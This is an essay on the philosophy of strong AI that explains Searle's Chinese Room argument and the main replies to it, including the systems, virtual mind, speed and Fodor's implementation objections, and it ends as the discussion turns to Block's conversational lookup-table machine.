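# Strong AI and the problem of explaining how symbol manipulation could produce a mind

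## What strong AI claims and what it has to explain

Strong AI is the thesis in the philosophy of mind that a computer running the right program has a mind in the same literal sense that a person does, whatever the computer is made of. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) named the thesis in order to argue against it. As Searle (1980) described it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, its supporters claim that the programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program explains how human beings do the same.

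His main example was a set of programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Did he eat the hamburger? No sentence of the story settles the matter, yet people answer that he did not. Schank's machines could give answers of the same kind, because the programmers had supplied a stock of general information about restaurants. A supporter of strong AI concludes that the machine understands the story, and that anyone who wants to know how people understand it can look at the program. (Searle added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank himself.)

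One can accept the first claim and doubt the second. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who created the programming language Lisp, disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could understand Chinese. But in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) also complained that a program that understands can at best illustrate a theory of understanding, and is no more a theory itself than a man who understands is.

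Weak AI, in Searle's terms, is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. They let psychologists state hypotheses precisely and test them. This view does not imply that a computer has a mind, and Searle did not object to it.

Outside philosophy, "strong AI" now often means a system that matches or exceeds human ability at most kinds of task. This sense concerns capability and is independent of Searle's. A system could outdo people at everything and have no mind, and someone who accepts strong AI in Searle's sense could hold that a modest story program of the 1970s already understood a little. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he took human beings to be machines of a kind, but he denied that anything could think solely because it ran the right program.

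### Rules over shapes

Here, a program is a set of rules for handling symbols that are identified by their shape alone. This is what Searle meant by calling programs "formal". The shapes and the rules make up the syntax, and what the symbols mean or refer to is their semantics.

A very small machine shows how much syntax alone can do. It reads a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and tracks whether it has seen an even or an odd number of 1s. It has two states, EVEN and ODD, and starts in EVEN.

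| Present state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EVEN | EVEN | ODD |
| ODD | ODD | EVEN |

Given the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine goes to ODD, stays there, returns to EVEN and ends in ODD, which is correct because the string has three 1s.

An electrician can build this from relays, which are electrically operated switches, arranged so that each pulse flips the circuit from one stable setting to the other. A clockmaker can build it from gears, with a pointer that makes half a turn for every 1, so that up means EVEN and down means ODD. Two people can do it with a hat, which the wearer hands to the other person whenever someone calls out "one" and keeps on "zero". Neither has to count or know what the exercise is for. All three arrangements carry out the same program by the standard definition in *What Is Functionalism?* (Block 2007), under which a system realises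 a machine table if its inputs, outputs and states stand in the relations that the table lists. In philosophy, implementation is the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out. Multiple realisation is the occurrence of one kind of state or process in physically different systems.

Every version runs the same if the words EVEN and ODD are replaced with A and B. The same table also describes a lamp with a push-button, if a 1 is a press and the second state is the lamp being lit. The table doesn't determine whether the machine's states are about numbers, lamps, or nothing at all.

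Thoughts seem different. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and philosophers call this property intentionality, a term that has no special connection with intending. Beliefs and desires have intentionality, but a vague anxiety directed at nothing in particular does not. Searle pointed out that the belief that it is raining is defined by its content and not by any particular shape, since people can express it in many different sentences and languages.

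### The case for computationalism

The idea that minds might be programs grew out of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role: what causes it, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. The material that plays the role does not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares mental states to doorstops, since anything that holds a door open is a doorstop.

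Block shows how such a definition works with a deliberately silly miniature. Suppose the whole truth about pain were that pin pricks cause it, that it causes worry and loud noises, and that worry causes a wrinkled brow. Then a creature *y* is in pain exactly when

∃x₁ ∃x₂ [pin pricks cause x₁, and x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, and x₂ causes brow-wrinkling, and *y* has x₁].

The words "pain" and "worry" no longer appear. A pattern of causes remains, containing two unnamed states that could be realized in either nerve tissue or silicon. Functionalists expect the same method to work for a far richer psychology. Computationalism is the form of functionalism that takes the defining roles to be computational, so that having a mind consists in carrying out certain computations. If that is right, the same mind could exist in any material that can carry out those computations, a consequence called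 substrate independence.

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, developed the position in a series of papers that Shagrir, in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism* (2005), dates from 1960 to 1967. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined robots that speak English and know nothing of their own construction. Whenever something looks red to one of them, a switch inside it, flip-flop 72, is on. Putnam thought the robots' philosophers should not conclude that seeming to see red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on, because robots with a different construction might have the same psychology and could use the words "it looks red" in the same sense. He kept the robots' "sensations" in quotation marks and argued only that talk about them has the same logic as talk about ours.

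By 1967 Putnam had a positive theory, set out in the paper he reprinted in 1975 as *The nature of mental states*. It uses machine tables that give, for every combination of an internal state and a full set of sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and each movement. The parity machine is a limiting case in which every probability is 0 or 1. If the table truly describes an organism, it is the organism's functional organisation relative to that description. Putnam proposed that being in pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A creature capable of pain would need something like a set of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage and whose signals rank very low among its preferences.

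Putnam's opponents identified pain with a physical-chemical state of the brain. Their theory required a state that mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that can suffer all share when in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in. Putnam accepted that such a state might exist, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are nearly identical in structure. But the theory had to hold for every psychological state. A single state, such as hunger, that had different chemistry in mammals and octopuses would refute it, and he thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists. He considered the functional hypothesis more plausible because we identify hunger and thirst by what animals do, and similar behaviour is some reason to suspect similar organisation but a much weaker reason to suspect similar chemistry.

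Putnam's argument favours organisation over chemistry as what all pains have in common, provided that pain or hunger occurs in physically different forms, which later philosophers have disputed. It gives much less reason to think that organisation is enough for pain. Putnam conceded that hunger looks functionally alike across species partly because of how we identify hunger, and he offered his proposal as a schema that psychologists would have to fill in. He later rejected it, and Shagrir holds him largely responsible for its decline.

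A different kind of support came from Newell and Simon, who wrote programs. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), a lecture published in 1976, they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Their physical symbol system hypothesis was that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that anything generally intelligent will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any such system that is large enough can, with further organisation, act intelligently.

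They presented this as an empirical generalisation, not a theorem. Their evidence was twenty years of programs that played chess, solved puzzles and handled some natural language, along with programs that modelled how people solve problems. Some of these models drew on records of subjects thinking aloud. They also counted the lack of an equally specific rival hypothesis as evidence.

The hypothesis concerns intelligent action, meaning behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its surroundings. Newell and Simon held that we can recognise such behaviour by its effects. Their lecture does not mention consciousness, so someone could accept the whole hypothesis and still reject strong AI. Searle read them as going further in other work. He cites a 1963 paper in which they claimed that computers have exactly the kind of cognition that humans have, and a later lecture in which Newell described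 the essence of the mental as the operation of a physical symbol system.

### Four questions

Strong AI still has defenders. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) sets out a research programme that assumes consciousness depends on functional organisation and could arise in a computer. Fitz grants that the standard replies to Searle are not decisive, though "they show where strong computationalism must carry its weight". A supporter of strong AI has to explain how running a program could produce a mind, which means answering four questions. Fitz raises versions of the first three.

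1. When does a piece of matter run a given program? The relays and the hat are easy cases, because someone arranged them to fit the table. But Putnam remarked in passing that "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description". If a rock runs every program under some description or other, it tells us nothing about minds to say that they are programs.

2. Where does meaning come from? The parity table fits a counter and a lamp equally well, so whatever makes a state about one of them has to come from somewhere other than the table. Newell and Simon's notion of designation is the beginning of an answer. Their model for it, however, was a list in a computer's memory whose entries give access to other lists, and it is a further step from there to a thought about a hamburger.

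3. Where does felt experience come from? Philosophers call it phenomenal consciousness: there is something it is like to be in pain. Block regards this as the major weakness of functionalism, since it seems clearly conceivable that a state could have the causal role of pain and not be a pain. The question needs an answer separate from the one about meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone might hold that a program can create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could have a dog's level of consciousness without understanding language.

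4. How alike must two systems be to share a type of cognition, that is, a kind of mental process such as understanding a sentence? Imagine a second parity machine that keeps a running total of the 1s and checks at the end whether the total is divisible by two. It gives the same answers as the two-state machine by a different route. Are they doing the same thing? Putnam's own example raises the difficulty too. A human and an octopus surely do not have the same machine table, so if both can be hungry, something looser than identity of tables must be enough. He spoke of similar transition probabilities "within wide and ill defined limits" and left the limits to future psychology.

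Searle argued that a science of mind has to distinguish systems that have minds from those that do not, and that the difference must be intrinsic to the systems. Otherwise any observer could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He thought supporters of strong AI were in danger of failing this test. If an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand too, because at some level of description it processes information and instantiates any number of programs.

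The remark that provoked Searle most came from McCarthy (1979), who wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle replied that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, that the study of the mind starts from such facts, and that any theory that implies otherwise is false. He openly asserted this without argument, but his other point does not depend on it. If a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense that our children do, then minds are nearly everywhere, and strong AI can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from other things.

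McCarthy's position was more guarded than that. His thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, but it has no opinion on anything else, including whether the heat is on. He defended the example "partly as a provocation". In his reply to Searle, he denied that telephones and light switches believe anything. He wrote that ascribing belief is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, as when an adult tells a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. To be ascribed well, beliefs should be reasonably consistent, for example, and should help explain what the machine does.

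So McCarthy did not attribute minds to everything. His account still fails Searle's condition, because he described the reasons for ascribing beliefs as epistemological, meaning that they concern the limits on what an observer can find out, predict and conveniently say. Strong AI requires a fact about the computer that is true regardless of who observes it.

### Debts and refutations

A theory can be true even if its supporters cannot yet answer every question it raises. Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis with the germ theory of disease. Pasteur's theory gave investigators a kind of cause to look for, and much of the later work was finding the organism behind each disease. Someone who cannot yet say how computation gives rise to experience may be in the position of a physician who accepts the germ theory but has not found the germ. Searle's biological naturalism also leaves a question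 unanswered. It holds that minds depend on causal powers of living brains that running a program does not supply, but Searle did not identify those powers.

A functionalist can also reject part of the demand for explanation. Putnam argued that once we identify light with electromagnetic radiation, we can't sensibly ask why one accompanies the other, because they are the same thing. Likewise, if pain is a functional state, we can't sensibly ask why that state always comes with pain. This is a serious reply, but it first needs a reason to identify pain with a functional state. Putnam's reason was that the functional state explains pain behaviour. Critics want an explanation of the feeling of pain, and on that point the reply assumes what they dispute.

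Refuting strong AI takes more than pointing to a gap, and how much more depends on the logical form of the claim. Strong AI says that for at least one program, running it is sufficient for having a mind:

∃P ∀x (x runs P → x has a mind).

If one system runs a program and has no mind, running that program is not sufficient for having a mind, even if other systems that run it do have minds. The system can be imaginary, as long as it is possible, because strong AI claims that having a mind consists in running the program. Ruling out one program doesn't rule out the others, so a critic who wants to refute strong AI outright needs a way to describe a mindless system for every program. Searle thought the Chinese Room provided one. In it, a man follows a program's rules by hand and answers in a language he doesn't understand at all. Searle argued that a person could follow any formal principles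 the programmers chose without understanding.

A defender of strong AI can respond to a case like this by denying that the system runs the program, or by insisting that it has a mind after all. If neither answer works, running the program is not sufficient for a mind, though computation might still be necessary for one or contribute to one. Searle admitted that he had not disproved these weaker claims, but said nobody had given a reason to believe them.

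The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions programs that beat the world chess champion, write college essays and pass law exams, and later systems have gone well beyond that. Such performance is the right kind of evidence for a hypothesis about intelligent action, such as Newell and Simon's, but it bears only indirectly on strong AI. Functionalists themselves supplied the reason when they argued against behaviourists, who equated mental states with dispositions to behave. Block recounts Putnam's example of perfect actors who are in pain but have all the behavioural dispositions of people who are not, and perfect pretenders who are not in pain but have all the dispositions of people who are. If functionalists are right, what goes on inside a system matters, and behaviour is only a clue to it. An exam script does not show what program produced it, whether the symbols meant anything to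 the machine, or whether producing it felt like anything. Similarly, the two parity machines give the same answer for every string, so nobody could tell from their answers which one keeps a running total.

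## The Chinese Room and its operator who understands nothing

A machine's answers do not show whether its symbols mean anything to it, so Searle proposed to take the machine's place. He thought a good way to test a theory of mind was to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked on the principles the theory applies to all minds. He applied this test to Schank's story program.

Besides the story of the burned hamburger, Searle tells one in which the customer is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before paying the bill. Schank's machines could also answer correctly that this customer ate his hamburger. Schank's team stored the machines' information about restaurants in what they called a script.

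Searle imagines himself inside a locked room. He knows no Chinese and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. The people outside give him paper in three batches:

1. A large quantity of Chinese writing.
2. More Chinese writing, with rules in English for correlating it with the first batch.
3. A further set of Chinese symbols, with English rules that relate them to the other two batches and tell him which shapes to hand back.

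Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the shapes he hands back answers, and they call his English rules the program. For example, he might have to hand back shape 5 if shape 12 stands next to shape 40 in the third batch and shape 77 comes anywhere after shape 40 in the second. A reader of Chinese would recognise shape 40 as the word for hamburger, shape 77 as "burned" and shape 5 as "no". A working program would need a great many such rules and a lot of scratch paper, but he would only have to compare and copy shapes. He gets better at following the rules, and the programmers get better at writing them, until nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

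The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers too. To an outside observer, both sets of answers are equally good. But he knows what the English sentences mean, while in Chinese he only matches shapes. Since the same man produces both sets of answers, what he lacks in Chinese cannot be a mind. Searle adds that he understands some French and less German, but nothing in Chinese. He concludes that the computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he does not have in the room.

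Alan Turing, the British pioneer of the theory of computing, had put a person in the computer's place decades earlier. In a 1948 report he described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for someone to carry out by hand. His played chess, and the operator did not have to know the game, or even that the strings of symbols going in and out were moves. During the war Turing had written similar instructions in English for the human "computers" who helped to decipher German messages, and they did not need to know what the instructions were for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when a paper machine wins a game, one could say that the chess player is the operator, or the operator together with the instructions and the paper, or that nobody really plays. Chess is the easier case, because many people would accept that playing it takes only good moves, while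 few would accept that understanding a story takes only good answers.

### From the operator to everything in the room

Searle's wider thesis is that handling symbols by their shape can never by itself produce meaning. The narrow argument uses only the room. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program C for conversing in Chinese such that any computing system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
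2. I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

A computing system here is anything that can run a program, including a person. The argument is valid because premise 1 covers every system that runs C and premise 2 gives a counterexample. Searle also intends the argument to apply to every program, with the same man as the counterexample each time.

The problem is the word "I", which refers only to the operator. A computer that runs a story program has a processor, a memory, and a program and data stored in the memory. In the room, the man does the processor's work, and the rulebook, scratch paper and batches of symbols serve as the program, memory and data. If all of these together run C, then premise 2 is about only one part of what runs it. To reach his conclusion, Searle has to get from "the operator does not understand" to "nothing here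 understands". AI researchers had done little to settle what was supposed to do the understanding. A 1978 paper by Schank attributes it to the computer in the title and to the program in the text.

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Copeland identifies the fallacy as the step from the operator's lack of understanding to the room's. He compares it to concluding that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because one of its cleaners never has. The operator is only one part of the room, so his honest report that he understands nothing applies only to him. Asking the room would not help, because it would answer in fluent Chinese that it understands, and whether to believe such answers is the point in dispute.

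Copeland claims only that Searle's premise leaves open whether the room understands Chinese, and he thinks that a room running Schank's program would not. The computer scientist Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects to a later version of the comparison, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but the clerk's organisation may have some. He points out that the law creates organisations to own things on people's behalf, and that a room is nothing like that. This is true, but it doesn't make Searle's inference valid. If some wholes have properties that their parts lack, Searle needs a reason to think that understanding is different.

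### Memorising the rulebook

Those who offered Searle the systems reply, the most common response when he presented the example, went further than Copeland. They agreed that the man does not understand the story but held that the whole system does, including the ledger of rules, the paper and the stored symbols. Searle found it hard to take seriously the idea that adding some bits of paper to a person who doesn't understand Chinese could produce something that does. He also argued that the man could memorise the rules and stored symbols, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that is not in him, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle concluded that the system would not understand Chinese either, because it would be just a part of him.

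Copeland shows that this answer assumes that the system is part of the man, and that no part of a person can do something the person cannot. Searle gives no argument for the second assumption, and Copeland offers a counterexample. In it, researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without damaging his other abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with past and future. The man watches the formulas come and go on a screen but cannot understand them, and he cannot prove the theorems even though a part of him can.

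Searle could insist that the man on the couch can now prove theorems, whatever he says about it, but then a person's sincere denial of an ability would not be evidence that he lacks it, and the case against strong AI rests on such a denial by the man who memorised the rules. Searle could also restrict the principle to understanding. Copeland doubts this would help, because he thinks the counterexample works for any ability that a subsystem can exercise by sending its output directly into the outside world. Searle also cannot object that only whole people understand things, because elsewhere he is willing to say that his brain understands English.

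Damper considers the kidnapping story wildly implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more ordinary example from a 2002 paper by Copeland, in which parts of our brains solve tensor equations whenever we catch a cricket ball, though most of us cannot solve such equations ourselves. The brain may not literally solve them, but the burden of proof is now on Searle, because he needs the principle to be true and has not supported it.

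Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replied that they are "not even remotely alike", because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. This fairly describes what the man knows as he works through the rules, but the dispute is about whether it also describes what the Chinese subsystem knows. Searle answers that question from the man's point of view. He rightly accused his opponents of begging the question when they insisted that the system must understand, but here he begs it too.

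The philosopher Tim Crane raised a different doubt about the man outdoors. Someone who had memorised all the rules and went about among Chinese people would probably soon work out what many of the symbols meant. This gives strong AI little support, because he would have learned Chinese by seeing what people do with things such as hamburgers, and the rules would have been at most an aid.

### A mind that belongs to neither the man nor the room

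Block and the philosopher David Cole deny that the man becomes the system when he memorises it. In their view, the result would be more like multiple personality, with two people in one head. One speaks only English and the other only Chinese, so the English speaker's ignorance of what the Chinese answers mean is no evidence that nobody understands them. Daniel Dennett, another of Searle's early critics, similarly wrote that in the memorised version either two people inhabit one body or a second person has engulfed the English speaker.

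The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested a version of the virtual mind reply in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin took it up in 1989. Its defenders hold that running a program can create a new agent, and they credit that agent with understanding rather than the man or the room. The agent is distinct from both in roughly the way that a character in a video game is distinct from the console. The same console can create a stupid character who speaks only English and a clever one who speaks Chinese, and these traits belong to the characters, not to the console.

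Cole supports the reply by asking what a conversation with the room would be like. Schank's program answered a few questions about what other people did in restaurants. A program that could pass for a person in unrestricted conversation would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories, opinions and personality, apart from his industriousness, would have no effect on them. So if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than the operator.

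Cole also imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers come from someone who denies knowing any Korean, and the Korean answers come from someone with different memories and beliefs who denies knowing any Chinese. If there are minds behind the answers, there must be two, since one mind cannot both know Chinese and not know it. Two different minds can't both be identical to the operator, or both be identical to the whole room. One of them still could be, but there is no reason to pick one over the other, so Cole concludes that neither is.

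Both arguments are conditional. Cole's cases show whose mind it would be if there were one, but they give no reason to think there is one. A novelist can write letters between two characters who share no language, and nobody infers that the novelist's head contains two extra people. The room's behaviour alone is not enough to show that there is a mind either, as functionalists themselves argued against the behaviourists.

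But a defender of strong AI does not have to prove that the mind exists in order to escape the narrow argument. It is enough to restate the thesis:

∃P ∀x [x runs P → ∃m (x's running P gives rise to m, and m understands Chinese)].

Here m may be the thing that runs the program or something else. To refute this version, Searle would have to show that the man could run any such program without *anything* coming to understand Chinese, and the man's ignorance rules out only the man himself. Maudlin concluded that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds existing at once.

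Shaffer (2009) thinks that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but that another version succeeds, which holds that understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation in some possible worlds. If so, Searle could not claim that such understanding is impossible. This version still falls well short of establishing strong AI, which requires the program to produce understanding in every case.

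The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has defended Searle on this point for decades, although he disagrees with him on others. He regards the memorised version as decisive, and he considers the claim that Searle's head would contain a second system that understands to be an ad hoc speculation, adopted only to save a theory. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined the room enlarged to the size of India, with the inhabitants carrying out the steps. He found it very implausible that, when a person carries out a procedure, some disembodied understanding would accompany it without affecting that person's own consciousness.

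Harnad is right that nobody would have thought of the second mind without the theory. But those who hold that minds consist in running programs were already committed to this consequence and did not invent it to answer the Chinese Room argument. Penrose's complaint is weaker, because the virtual mind reply predicts that the operator will notice nothing. He restates the reply and calls it implausible. Still, a mind that makes no difference to the person who produces it is hard to test for.

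In 2005, Christian Kaernbach tried to test whether people come to understand symbols by manipulating them according to rules. His participants learned the arithmetic of a finite field, a number system with finitely many numbers in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. In the field with five numbers, for example, counting starts again from 0 after 4, so 3 + 4 = 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so participants would see this sum as a rule that D and E give C. They worked first from a table and later from memory, like Searle when he memorizes the rules and leaves the room. They mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of what the letters stood for.

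To look for understanding that participants could not report, Kaernbach compared their pattern of reaction times with that of a control group who knew what the letters meant. The two patterns were quite similar. He attributed the similarity to memory load and to response priming, in which one answer affects the speed of the next. Both effects can occur when people handle the letters without knowing what they mean, and he found no trace of hidden knowledge.

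The result fits what Searle would expect, but it provides little evidence for or against virtual minds. Defenders of virtual minds expect one to arise from a program rich enough to hold a conversation, and a small table of letters is not such a program. They also say the new mind is distinct from the operator's, so it is unclear why it should affect the operator's reaction times.

### Whether the man runs the program

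Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, came to deny that the man runs C, which both sides have so far assumed. In 1980 he had conceded to Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, and had looked to a robot's causal connections with the world to supply what was missing. By 1991 he had changed his approach and held that a system instantiates a program only if each symbol is the proximate cause of its effect, with no person in between who reads it and acts on it. By this standard the man in the room does not instantiate the machine that a Chinese speaker's brain instantiates. His ignorance would then be irrelevant to the claim that anything strongly equivalent to such a brain (following the same procedure on the same basic operations) can speak Chinese.

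Searle called Fodor's criticism perhaps the most desperate anyone had made of the Chinese Room argument. He took Fodor to be claiming, without any supporting argument, that the man fails to carry out the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to carry them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the exchange without taking sides.

Fodor's restriction would be hard for a functionalist to accept. Two people passing a hat would no longer implement the parity machine, and Turing's paper machine would not run a chess program. Functionalists let any material play a causal role, so they would have to explain why an obedient clerk cannot. They could answer that the man's obedience depends on his beliefs and wishes, so the causes in the room form a different pattern from those in the brain. That may be so, but a pattern that includes the inner workings of each component is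 much more detailed than a machine table, and few systems apart from brains would share it.

Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, gives a different argument against Searle's assumption that the room can run any program. Sprevak traces the assumption to a misuse of the Church–Turing thesis. On its usual reading, the thesis states that a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can compute anything that a person can work out by following a definite step-by-step procedure. The thesis concerns which answers a machine can get from which inputs, and does not imply that one machine can run every other machine's program. The parity machine with two states and the one that keeps a running total compute the same function by different programs, and a device built to run one program need not be able to run the other.

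Suppose a program requires many processes to run at the same time and affect one another. A man with one pencil can work out what the processes would produce by taking them in turn, but he is then following a different procedure. Copeland makes a related point about neural networks, in which simple units excite and inhibit one another. A man who works through a simulation of such a network is not himself a network of that kind, so his failure to understand does not prove that the network would not understand either.

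Filipovic (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, notes that Sprevak, unlike most of Searle's critics, agrees with him that there is no understanding in the room. Sprevak concludes that one can accept this and still hold that understanding consists in running a program, provided the room cannot run that program. This is a gap in the claim that Searle's argument covers every program. Anyone who wants to use this gap has to say which features stop the man from running a program and why understanding should depend on them. The gap does not support the view that Schank's programs understood stories, since a patient man could follow those programs by hand.

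### Slowness and the trust we place in intuition

Readers of the Chinese Room argument must judge what it would be like to be a man nobody could ever meet. If each Chinese character in an answer took a hundred billion elementary steps, and the man did one step a second without rest, he would need more than three thousand years per character. Dennett, who called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", argued in 1987 that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out the relevant changes in its surroundings fast enough to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. On this view, the man might lack intelligence while a fast computer running the same program had it.

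Maudlin disagreed, arguing that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Dennett's answer also creates a difficulty for strong AI, because the same program can run at any speed. If understanding requires speed, then running the right program is not sufficient for it, which is what Searle set out to prove.

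A better defence of strong AI is that the room's slowness distorts our judgement. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued this with an example from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. But the magnet's waves oscillate far too slowly for the eye to detect. In Pinker's view, Searle has similarly slowed computation until we no longer recognise it as understanding. The comparison would be stronger if strong AI had a theory comparable to Maxwell's theory of light. Physicists trust Maxwell's theory over what the dark room seems to show because the theory explains a great deal and makes precise predictions. No theory yet explains how computation at any speed produces understanding, so we have less reason to override our intuition about the Chinese Room.

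Damper traces the trouble to the thought experiment's lack of detail. Readers have to imagine for themselves what memorising and running the program would involve, and they imagine it differently. He recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used them, and he asks at what point he stopped merely following rules. He grants that a teacher helps a child to engage with problems and that the man in the room has no such help. But he objects that Searle claims to know what it would be like to be that man, when nobody can know this.

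Some critics have also questioned whether the man really understands nothing. Larry Hauser accused Searle of inferring this too quickly from the fact that it seems obvious. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but perhaps someone could understand Chinese without being aware of it. That would stretch the usual meaning of "understand" a long way, since the man cannot translate a single sentence, follow an order given in Chinese, or say whether a story is about hamburgers or funerals. His not understanding Chinese is among the safest assumptions in the narrow argument. The intuition about everything else in the room deserves more suspicion, because there we have neither the man's testimony nor much experience with similar cases.

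### A strong reading and a weak one

People have drawn two conclusions from the Chinese Room, which differ greatly in strength and require different premises. The stronger is that no program is sufficient for understanding. The weaker is that even if two systems give the right answers and run the right program, this does not by itself show that they share a type of cognition.

| Premise | Strong reading | Weak reading |
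|---|---|---|
| The man runs the program | Needed for every program that might produce understanding | Needed for one program |
| The man does not understand Chinese | Needed | Needed |
| Nothing else in the room, and nothing the running program creates, understands Chinese | Needed | Not needed |

Searle wanted the strong reading. He said explicitly that his point was not that machines with different programs can give the same outputs. So the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents the room as an intended counterexample to both behaviourism, because the man acts as if he understood Chinese, and functionalism, because he can do so by following any program we choose. Functionalists can welcome the attack on behaviourism. The attack on functionalism works only if nothing else in the room understands Chinese, and Searle relied for this on a part–whole principle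 that is unsupported. His argument therefore does not establish the strong reading, though it may still be true.

Even the strong reading allows that a computer might understand something because of properties its program does not specify. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, objects that the argument misses what he calls AI proper, the claim that computers can think or already do.

The objections to the strong reading do not defeat the weak one. Suppose an electronic computer runs the same program as the man in the room and gives the same answers. The man reads English sentences and obeys them, but nobody does so in the computer. The two systems therefore differ in at least one type of cognition, whether or not either of them understands Chinese. A functionalist will answer that reading the rules is part of how the room implements the program, and that we should compare what the two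 programs do. This view is reasonable, but it adds a premise about which level of description determines the type of cognition, and we cannot establish that premise from the answers or the program. Fodor also relied on such a premise when he held that a person who reads and acts on the symbols undermines the equivalence.

Under the weak reading, someone can infer that everything that runs C produces understanding only if they have other grounds for believing that understanding consists in running C.

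Herbert Simon, co-author of the physical symbol system hypothesis, and his colleague Eisenstadt responded to the Chinese Room argument in a 2002 paper by separating two theses. Logical strong AI holds that any program that passes the Turing test, by passing for a person in typed conversation, necessarily understands. They accepted that Searle had refuted this thesis. Empirical strong AI holds that a computer can be programmed to convincingly satisfy our ordinary criteria of understanding, and they held that his argument does not refute it. They compared the room to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its trainer. They thought close observation would expose the man in the room too, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they did not explain how, or how this would affect the argument.

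A computationalist loses little by giving up logical strong AI. Logical strong AI ties understanding to success in a test, whereas strong AI in Searle's sense ties it to the right program, and a program might pass the test without being the right one. Empirical strong AI needs a definition of understanding that investigators can apply, and Simon and Eisenstadt took theirs from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. On this definition, to understand a word is to have an intension for it, which is roughly a way of telling what the word applies to. The intension determines the word's extension, the things it does apply to. Simon and Eisenstadt examined three existing programs and concluded that the programs use suitable intensions, acquired by associating words with things detected through sensory stimuli. They thought understanding was easier to establish in a machine than in a human being, since anyone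 can inspect a program.

The weak reading calls for this kind of evidence, because it concerns how a system produces its answers and what its words are connected to. Searle would reply that a machine could satisfy these criteria and still understand nothing. Simon and Eisenstadt's best evidence also depends on sensory connections with things in the world, and a program specifies only what to do with the signals that arrive. If they are right about their three programs, those machines understand some words, but partly because of connections that the man in the room lacks.

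## A lookup table that converses like a person

Simon and Eisenstadt credited Searle with refuting the thesis that anything that passes the Turing test must understand. A simpler counterexample already existed, and a computationalist can fully accept it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a fixed length and replies only by looking up its next line.

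English has a finite number of words, so a typist working for an hour can produce only a finite number of different strings of sentences. Some of those strings read as conversations in which at least one speaker makes sense throughout. Block supposes that a large and clever team of programmers records all of these on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with the three sentences typed so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. To keep the machine in character, the programmers might record what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at a teletype.

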